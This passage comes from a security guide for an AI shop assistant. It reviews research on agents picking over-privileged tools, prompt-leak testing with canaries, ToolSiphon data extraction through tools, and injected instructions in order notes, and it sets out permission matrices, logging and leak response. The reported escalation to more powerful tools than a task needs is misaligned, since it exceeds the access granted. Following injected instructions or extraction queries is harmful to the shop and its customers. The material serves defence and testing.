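Tool errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one of the weaker tools and in another 35 after trying two. A shop that tests its assistant only when everything works would miss most of this behaviour. The behaviour would be less common in normal use than in the experiment, because tools rarely fail so often.

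Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test with eight models in October 2026 (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). They labelled each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared these labels with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and, if a tool failed, to retry it or try others at the same level before moving up. The table shows how often six of the models moved to a more powerful tool too early, and how often they completed the task without using a more powerful tool.

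| Model | Too early: no guidance | Too early: labels | Too early: instruction | Too early: both | Completed safely: no guidance | Completed safely: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
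| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The "too early" columns overstate how much the labels helped, because they count a model only if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones. Each weaker tool failed once and then worked, so a model that tried all three and then moved up had still given up too soon. With labels alone, the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B moved up too early fell by 19.3 percentage points, but the share in which it used a powerful tool after trying all three weaker ones rose by 15.1 points, so the labels mostly delayed the move. The instruction did more to prevent it, probably because it told the models to retry.

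The content of the labels mattered. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead didn't reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, and clearly increased it in two. In a smaller test on two models, most of the original labels' benefit remained when 30% of their values were random numbers. Developers can therefore get some benefit from rough labels, but the labels have to come from a source that attackers can't edit.

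A model can also avoid powerful tools and still fail at most of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used one, but with no guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. In most scenarios it tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is a cautious response to a real outage, but a customer would have to come back later. Adding the labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%, often because the model called tools that did not exist.

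The two studies' results also differ for Llama. Yang, Bu and colleagues measured a rate of 55.9% for early use of powerful tools, while the rate in the October test was 12.9% without guidance, perhaps because the researchers ran the model differently. This gap suggests that results for a single model and setup may not hold in other setups. By November 2026, most of the models tested had successors that might do better.

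Even with both the instruction and the labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at least once in 39.3% of the scenarios. The shop could label its tools with almost no effort, but if it gives staff a tool that edits the order database directly, it should not rely on the model to avoid that tool when find_order fails.

### When to ask a person

Asking a person to approve each risky call protects less than it seems to, because people get used to approving. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

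That figure shows that these prompts stopped few actions, so many of them probably took up users' attention without changing the result. It also suggests, but does not prove, that users had stopped paying attention. Most of what a coding agent asks to do may be harmless, in which case a careful user would also approve most of it. Measuring fatigue would require knowing which requests deserved a refusal, for instance by including some bad ones on purpose, or checking whether people approve more as the prompts accumulate.

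The shop can keep staff approvals rare by having the server approve or reject every request it can. A $40 refund on the customer's own order needs no staff approval, and the server should reject a refund on a stranger's order without involving staff. Staff then see only requests that are above a limit or doubtful for some other reason. The MCP specification raises a similar concern about step-up authorization, since badly chosen scopes can make an application prompt the user repeatedly.

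It also matters who approves a tool call. Asking customers to confirm that they want a refund protects them from an injected instruction. But a dishonest customer will also confirm a fraudulent refund, so the confirmation does not establish that the shop owes them money. Someone who represents the shop has to approve a $150 refund.

The approval screen should show the order, the amount and the receiving card as the server recorded them. A summary written by the model could be wrong or repeat a persuasive story from the customer. The server should tie the approval to that exact call and make the approval expire after a short time. If the amount changes from $150 to $250 after an employee agrees, the employee has to decide again.

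Some developers use another language model as the approver, which avoids reviewer fatigue. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa warn that attackers can manipulate such a monitor too. It may help choose which calls a person should review, but it shouldn't replace the ownership check or the refund limits.

### When permitted reads add up to a copy

Reading can add up just as refunds do. A company might let customers ask questions about its technical manuals but not download them. A customer who asks enough questions may be able to piece together most of the manuals' contents from the answers.

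*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much data an attacker can extract through an agent's tools. The attack program, ToolSiphon, sends the agent ordinary-looking questions and uses details from its final answers, the only output available to the program, to choose the next question. The researchers tested it on document collections, databases and search engines, using six datasets. After 200 questions, it had recovered an average of 74.3% of the records when given rough information about what the agent's other tools did, and 66.3% without it. The best earlier method, which the researchers adapted for the comparison, recovered 47.0% and 42.2% under the same conditions.

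When the researchers tested ToolSiphon on tools with permission levels, the attack could not recover records above the attacker's own level. But of the 4,626 tools they surveyed in three collections, 56.2% lacked tool-level permissions. The shop's find_order checks ownership, so a customer who asks a thousand questions can only assemble a copy of their own orders. Copying the help pages would reveal nothing private, because they are already public.

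Filtering the questions was much less effective. The table shows the share of records ToolSiphon recovered under two of the defences when it had information about what the other tools did.

| Data behind the tool | No defence | Keyword filter | Instruction to refuse extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health documents | 82% | 77% | 58% |
| E-mail database | 59% | 58% | 42% |
| Legal search engine | 74% | not stated | 63% |

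A model that judged the intent of each question helped more than the keyword filter but didn't stop the attack, because no single question looked suspicious. A filter that compared answers with the stored text missed paraphrases. Requiring more or stricter arguments reduced recovery by only about seven percentage points.

Quotas and shorter results address the total directly. If each account may make q queries in a period and each answer contains at most k records, then m accounts can obtain at most

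m × q × k

records in that period. With 20 queries a day and three records per answer, one account gets at most 60 records a day, and some of those will be repeats. Zang and colleagues did not include quotas among the defences they compared, but their other results suggest that a quota would help. ToolSiphon kept finding new records as its number of questions increased. When they held that number at 200 and enlarged the source to 700 and then 1,000 records, the share it recovered went down.

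Returning fewer records lowers k, and permitting fewer fields, for instance by leaving out the buyer's phone number, makes each record less valuable.

Quotas are harder to set when honest users also need a lot of data. Zang and colleagues sent ordinary medical questions from a public collection to the health tool. The answers covered 41% of its records after 200 questions and 53% after 1,000. With ToolSiphon, 200 questions covered 82%. A limit on the number of questions would have affected ordinary users as well as ToolSiphon, so the developer has to know how much a normal user asks before setting one.

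In the shop, the main risk comes from employees. Suppose a support employee may look up any customer's order but may not use export_customers. At 400 lookups a day, that employee could collect 100,000 records in 250 working days, including much of the data in the blocked export. If the job normally takes 50 lookups a day, the server could require a manager's approval after 80. Leaving phone numbers and full addresses out of routine lookups would make the collected records much less useful.

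## Testing the defences and responding to a leak

The shop's prompt no longer contains secrets, each role sees only its own tools, and the server checks every refund. The shop has to test these changes before customers use this version. It should first ask what harm a leak could do, then measure how often the prompt leaks, and then test the tools without the model. The harm comes first because the shop has to remove a key from the prompt whatever the leak rate is.

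### Assuming that everything is public

A developer can run the publication test without attacking the application. The developer prints everything the model receives at the start of a conversation, for every role and with every tool definition, and gives it to a colleague who has an ordinary customer account. The colleague looks for anything a customer could do after reading it that other customers can't. The text should come from the running application rather than the developer's prompt file, because the host application may add settings or definitions from an outside tool server.

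Copying the text and embarrassing the shop are acceptable answers. Anything else is a defect that the developer has to fix somewhere other than in the wording. Suppose that several people have edited the shop's prompt since the developer first sorted it:

| What the colleague can now do | Result | Where to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the assistant's tone for another shop | Acceptable | Nowhere |
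| Post the instructions about angry customers online | Acceptable | Nowhere |
| Ask for export_customers by name | Acceptable only if the server refuses | The permission check on the server |
| Redeem a voucher code reserved for repeated complaints | Defect | The server, which should issue single-use codes |
| Use an access token from a tool's description | Defect | The tool server, with a new token |

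The colleague should try each action. A definition that helps someone plan an attack is tolerable if the attack fails, and the only way to find out is to try it. Someone who handles fraud should also read the text, since a programmer may not notice that a fraudster could make money from a sentence about vouchers.

### Planting canaries

To measure leakage, the developer puts a random string, or canary, in a test copy of the prompt, as Serpa and colleagues did with their planted secret. The shop should use a different string in each tool definition to identify which one leaked. If the string from export_customers appears in a customer's conversation, the tool catalogue is faulty too, because the customer's model should never have received that definition.

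A simple search misses a canary that the model has spelled out with hyphens. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, therefore removed everything except letters and digits from each answer before searching. They also decoded any text in base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, and searched again. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which uses a canary to detect whether models have trained on its test questions, also accepts near matches of at least 85%, which allows two wrong characters in a 16-character string. A canary with two wrong characters still shows that the model revealed the text, even though the same errors would make a stolen key useless.

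The search has to compare answers with the actual canary. When Feng and Stiller flagged any string that looked like one of their secrets, 4,974 of the 11,400 flagged answers contained the wrong value.

Canaries miss some leaks, because a model that paraphrases the whole prompt will probably leave out a meaningless string. The developer also needs a way to recognize the prompt's content when it has been reworded.

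### Why word-overlap scores mislead

Many studies measure how much meaning has leaked by counting the words the extracted text shares with the original. Li and colleagues give an example where this fails badly. The original instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarize them. One extracted text keeps the sentence almost unchanged but tells the agent to refuse each step. Another correctly restates the original instruction in different words, with labelled fields.

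| Score (maximum 100) | Opposite meaning, similar words | Same meaning, different form |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

Like the recovery score in PSM's search, ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L / (m + n). The original has 22 words and the reversed version 28, counting "user's" as two. They share 21, so the score is 42/50, or 84%. The words that reverse the meaning barely lower the score, and PSM's recovery score has the same weakness. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, but it also ranks the two texts in the wrong order.

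Li and colleagues chose this example to make their point, so it does not show how often such errors occur. They prefer the measures from their own tests, such as sentence meaning and key terms. Key terms have a similar problem with negation, because a text that reverses every rule can still contain most of those terms.

For a short prompt, the shop can use a checklist instead of scores. It lists the facts it wants to keep private, perhaps ten of them, and a reader marks which ones each conversation reveals correctly. A rule stated in reverse doesn't count. A model can do the first reading, but a person should check a sample of its decisions.

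### How many trials are enough

Each trial should be a whole conversation, because a persistent user will send more than one message. The public benchmarks in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a paper on detecting agents that leak credentials, contain only single messages, so the researchers wrote 50 artificial conversations to study leaks that build up over several turns. They treat those results as preliminary. The shop will probably have to write its own conversations too.

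If each independent trial has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in 299 trials is just under 5% (0.99^299). No leaks in 300 trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure of 299 and traces the reasoning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In general, ruling out a leak rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p clean trials.

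| Leak rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Chance of a leak in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% |

So even if none of 300 trials leaks the prompt, there could still be a 63% chance that someone extracts it within 100 attempts. The shop can accept that risk for its instructions on tone. If a trial leaks, the developer can calculate the bound with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to model outputs. One leak in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

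The rule assumes independent trials, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a model's outputs are not always independent. Feng and Stiller set their models to always choose the most likely next token, and an exact repeat of their test then produced the same answer every time. With those settings, sending one request 300 times counts as one trial. The shop needs 300 conversations that differ in approach, language and length, each in a new session.

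The trials also have to resemble what attackers would try, since 300 polite questions about parcels would come back clean from almost any assistant. Kaur compares how often an attack succeeds on a leaky system (q₁) and on a sound one (q₀). One failed attempt shifts the odds towards "sound" by a factor of

(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

In her illustration, if an attack works 90% of the time on leaky systems and 10% on sound ones, its failure gives a factor of 9. If it instead works 85% of the time on sound systems, the factor is only 1.5. The shop can check its attacks by first running them on a copy of the assistant without the defences. If they rarely succeed there, their failure on the real version is only weak evidence that the defences work.

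Leak tests often find nothing because they stop too early. Feng and Stiller trained open models on fictitious secrets and on refusals to reveal them, then had a search program try to recover the secrets. The program had recovered 18% of them after 16 queries per secret and 49% after 256. It had an advantage over a real attacker because it could use a score showing how much of the secret each answer contained. The secrets were also trained into the models rather than placed in a system prompt, so these percentages do not predict the shop's leak rate.

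In a second experiment, Feng and Stiller tried all 4,096 prompts that could be built from a fixed set of phrasings on 48 pairings of a secret with a trained model. Thirty pairings leaked at least once. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of those 30, mostly where seven or fewer of the 4,096 prompts caused a leak. Concentrating on the kinds of prompt that had already worked found many more leaks, but it did not reliably identify more leaking pairings, because there is no success to build on until one prompt works.

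Small technical differences also affected the results. Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts singly and in groups of eight. Of the 2,658 cases that leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one. One of the 48 pairings leaked only when the prompts ran in groups. The shop should therefore test through the same service and settings that its customers will use.

More testing lowers the bound but can't bring it to zero. Feng and Stiller prove that checking one leak is easy, but that for general models, certifying that no permitted prompt causes a leak is as hard as some of the hardest known problems in computing. The shop has no practical way to certify a hosted model, so it has to settle for a measured bound.

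### Testing permissions without the model

Permission checks are much easier to test conclusively, because ordinary code usually gives the same answer to the same request. The test program signs in as each kind of user and sends a tool call to the host application at the point where the model's call would normally arrive. This bypasses the model, so any refusal must come from elsewhere in the system.

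OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends keeping the expected results in an authorization matrix, a file that people can read and a program can run. Its sample program calls every function in every role and reports any response that differs from the matrix. The sample covers only functions and roles, so it would not detect a customer refunding somebody else's order. OWASP mentions data as an optional third dimension, which is the most important one for the shop.

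To test it, the shop needs two customer accounts with equal rights and different orders. AppSec Labs' service description, *authorization testing*, says the firm's testers ask clients for such a pair and report as untested any role they could not obtain. *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025), from the security consultancy NVISO, warns that testers tend to overlook these flaws because finding them takes manual work.

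This is the shop's matrix. Order 1047 cost $60, and the same buyer paid $300 for order 1052. The program restores the test data before each call, since an earlier refund would change the result.

| Tool call | Signed-out visitor | Buyer of 1047 and 1052 | Another customer | Support employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_help, any question | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| find_order, 1047 | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
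| issue_refund, $40 on 1047 | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| issue_refund, $150 on 1052 | Refused | Sent to staff | Refused | Allowed after approval of that exact call |
| export_customers | Unknown tool | Unknown tool | Unknown tool | Allowed only after choosing "export" |

The program then alters the arguments and the circumstances. Besides the cases in the refund policy, such as negative amounts, the shop should try these:

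| Change to the test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The call includes another customer's number | The server ignores it and uses the number from the session |
| Two $40 refunds on order 1047 arrive at the same moment | The server pays one and refuses the other |
| The same refund arrives twice with the same refund number | The server pays once |
| The order number does not exist | The reply is the same as for a stranger's order |
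| The card reference comes from another conversation | Refused |
| The order database is unavailable | Refused |
| An employee loses access while an export is running | The export stops |

The last case follows a scenario from Surapani and colleagues, in which a user permits an hour of database queries but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent still has its old credentials. The system needs a rule for queries already in progress.

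The cells marked "Allowed" matter as much as the refusals. Surapani and colleagues say studies almost always omit the false refusal rate, and they want researchers to report it alongside the rate of blocked attacks for the same tasks.

The matrix cannot detect an employee's assistant following a stranger's instructions, because the employee is allowed to make the resulting call. Detecting this requires a separate test with the model running. The shop puts a refund request in the delivery note of a test order and has an employee ask the assistant to summarize the notes. The test passes if the server issues no refund and records any attempted call. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a calendar invitation contains an instruction to send out salary information. Their system refuses because the instruction came from untrusted text and the user asked only for a summary of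 meetings, so it doesn't have to recognize the invitation as malicious.

### What to log

The shop needs a record of every tool call, including refused ones, to investigate misuse and settle disputes. Surapani and colleagues recommend logging the task, the user's authority, the arguments and results, the decision and the rule behind it, and where the content that prompted the call came from. For a refused refund, the shop's record could look like this:

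| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and conversation | 14:02:31, conversation 88213 |
| User | Customer 5521, signed in |
| Call | issue_refund, order 1048, $40 |
| Decision | Refused because the order belongs to another customer |
| Origin of the request | The customer's third message |
| Versions | Prompt 12, tool list 7, refund policy 4, and the exact model |

The record leaves out the payment key, session tokens, card numbers and addresses. As with tool results, the shop should build each record from a list of permitted fields. If staff need to know which credential a call used, the log can store the credential's name. Full conversations are riskier to store because customers sometimes type card numbers into a chat. The shop should keep these conversations in a separate store that few people can read, and delete them after a short time. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log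 is itself a valuable target.

An intruder may also try to erase the evidence. The log should accept new records but no edits, and the application that writes it should have no permission to delete anything. Each record can include a code calculated from the previous record, so that editing a record later breaks the chain. The shop also has to keep a recent code somewhere else, or an intruder with full control could recalculate the whole chain.

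A canary can also show whether secrets leak into the logs. The developer puts a fake payment key in the test version of the tool server, runs every tool and forces every kind of error. The key should not appear in the model's context, the answers or the logs.

### What to retest after a change

OWASP says that most authorization problems appear when a release adds or changes features and nobody works out the effect on permissions. It advises running the matrix at every release. The conversations cost more, so the shop can reserve them for changes that could affect leakage.

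| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Leak trials, the delivery-note test and a set of normal customer questions |
| New prompt wording | The publication test on the whole prompt, then leak trials |
| New or changed tool | The publication test on its definition, new rows in the matrix and the delivery-note test |
| New role, limit or policy | The whole matrix |
| New host application code | The whole matrix, the search for the fake key and the check for forged messages |
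| No known change | About 30 leak trials a month |

The monthly trials are meant to detect changes that the model's provider makes without telling the shop. Thirty trials without a leak rule out a leak rate of 10%, so the trials would probably reveal a large increase in the leak rate but not a rise from 1% to 3%.

### Responding to a leak

Suppose a customer posts the shop's whole prompt on a forum, and it contains an access token for the parcel-tracking service that a programmer pasted in while fixing a fault. The shop should act in this order:

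1. Cancel the exposed token.
2. Check the logs for misuse.
3. Repair any control that relied on secrecy.
4. Decide whether to reword the prompt.

Anyone who has read the post can use the token, so the shop should cancel it before investigating who posted it or how they got it. Losing tracking for an hour is usually less harmful than leaving the token active. The shop also has to stop queued calls and cancel any sessions opened with the token. These steps are necessary even if the forum agrees to delete the post, because other people may have copied it.

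The search for misuse should start from the day the token was added to the prompt, which the prompt's version history records. The person who posted it may not have been the first to extract it. The shop needs the tracking service's records as well as its own tool logs, because someone with the token can bypass the assistant and use the service directly. If those records show that a stranger read customers' addresses, the shop has to find out which customers' addresses were read and whether the law requires it to notify them.

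Putting a different canary in each version of the prompt helps date a leak. A separate canary for each conversation would also identify the account involved, but it should come at the end of the prompt so the provider can still reuse cached calculations.

The shop then repeats the publication test, this time with a text that is actually public. Any defect it finds needs a server-side fix and a new row in the matrix so that the fault doesn't return unnoticed. In this case, the shop moves the replacement token to the tool server and starts searching for credentials when it reviews prompt changes.

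Rewording the prompt comes last because the customer who extracted the old text can probably extract the new one the same way. Rewording makes sense if a sentence was wrong or needlessly rude. If the leaked text contained only instructions about tone and tool use, the shop can skip the first step, check the logs for unusual tool calls and leave the prompt alone.

### The acceptance checklist

Surapani and colleagues end their review with eight questions for developers to answer before deployment, with evidence such as a policy file, a log excerpt or a test result for each answer. They believe most current deployments would fail the questions on trusting the model's stated intentions and on combinations of tools, but this is a judgement from the literature and not a survey. In the checklist below, items 1 to 5 cover the prompt, the tests and the response to a leak, and items 6 to 13 adapt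 the review's questions to the shop. The shop should release a version only when it has the evidence for every item that applies.

| | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer who has read the full prompt and tool list can only copy them or embarrass the shop | Notes from the publication test for each role |
| 2 | The upper bound on the leak rate is acceptable for the text that remains | Number of conversations and leaks, with the model version |
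| 3 | Every call in the matrix gives the expected result, including the permitted ones | Test report for this release |
| 4 | No credential reaches the context, the answers or the logs | Search for the fake key |
| 5 | Staff can cancel every credential quickly | Date and duration of the last rehearsal |
| 6 | The system itself records which person each important call served | Log record of one refund |
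| 7 | An agent that receives a task from another has narrower, written permissions | Policy file, or a note that there is only one agent |
| 8 | Payments, messages and changes face an extra check after the model has read untrusted text | Result of the delivery-note test |
| 9 | Withdrawing permission also stops calls that are waiting or in progress | Result of the interrupted export |
| 10 | No permission depends on the model's own account of its intentions | Review of the policy code |
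| 11 | A non-expert can tell from the approval screen what they are allowing | Trial with a new employee |
| 12 | A customer can dispute a completed action, and the log can settle the matter | One dispute worked through from the log |
| 13 | No two permitted tools together reveal more than the task needs, unless a limit covers the combination | List of risky pairs and their limits |
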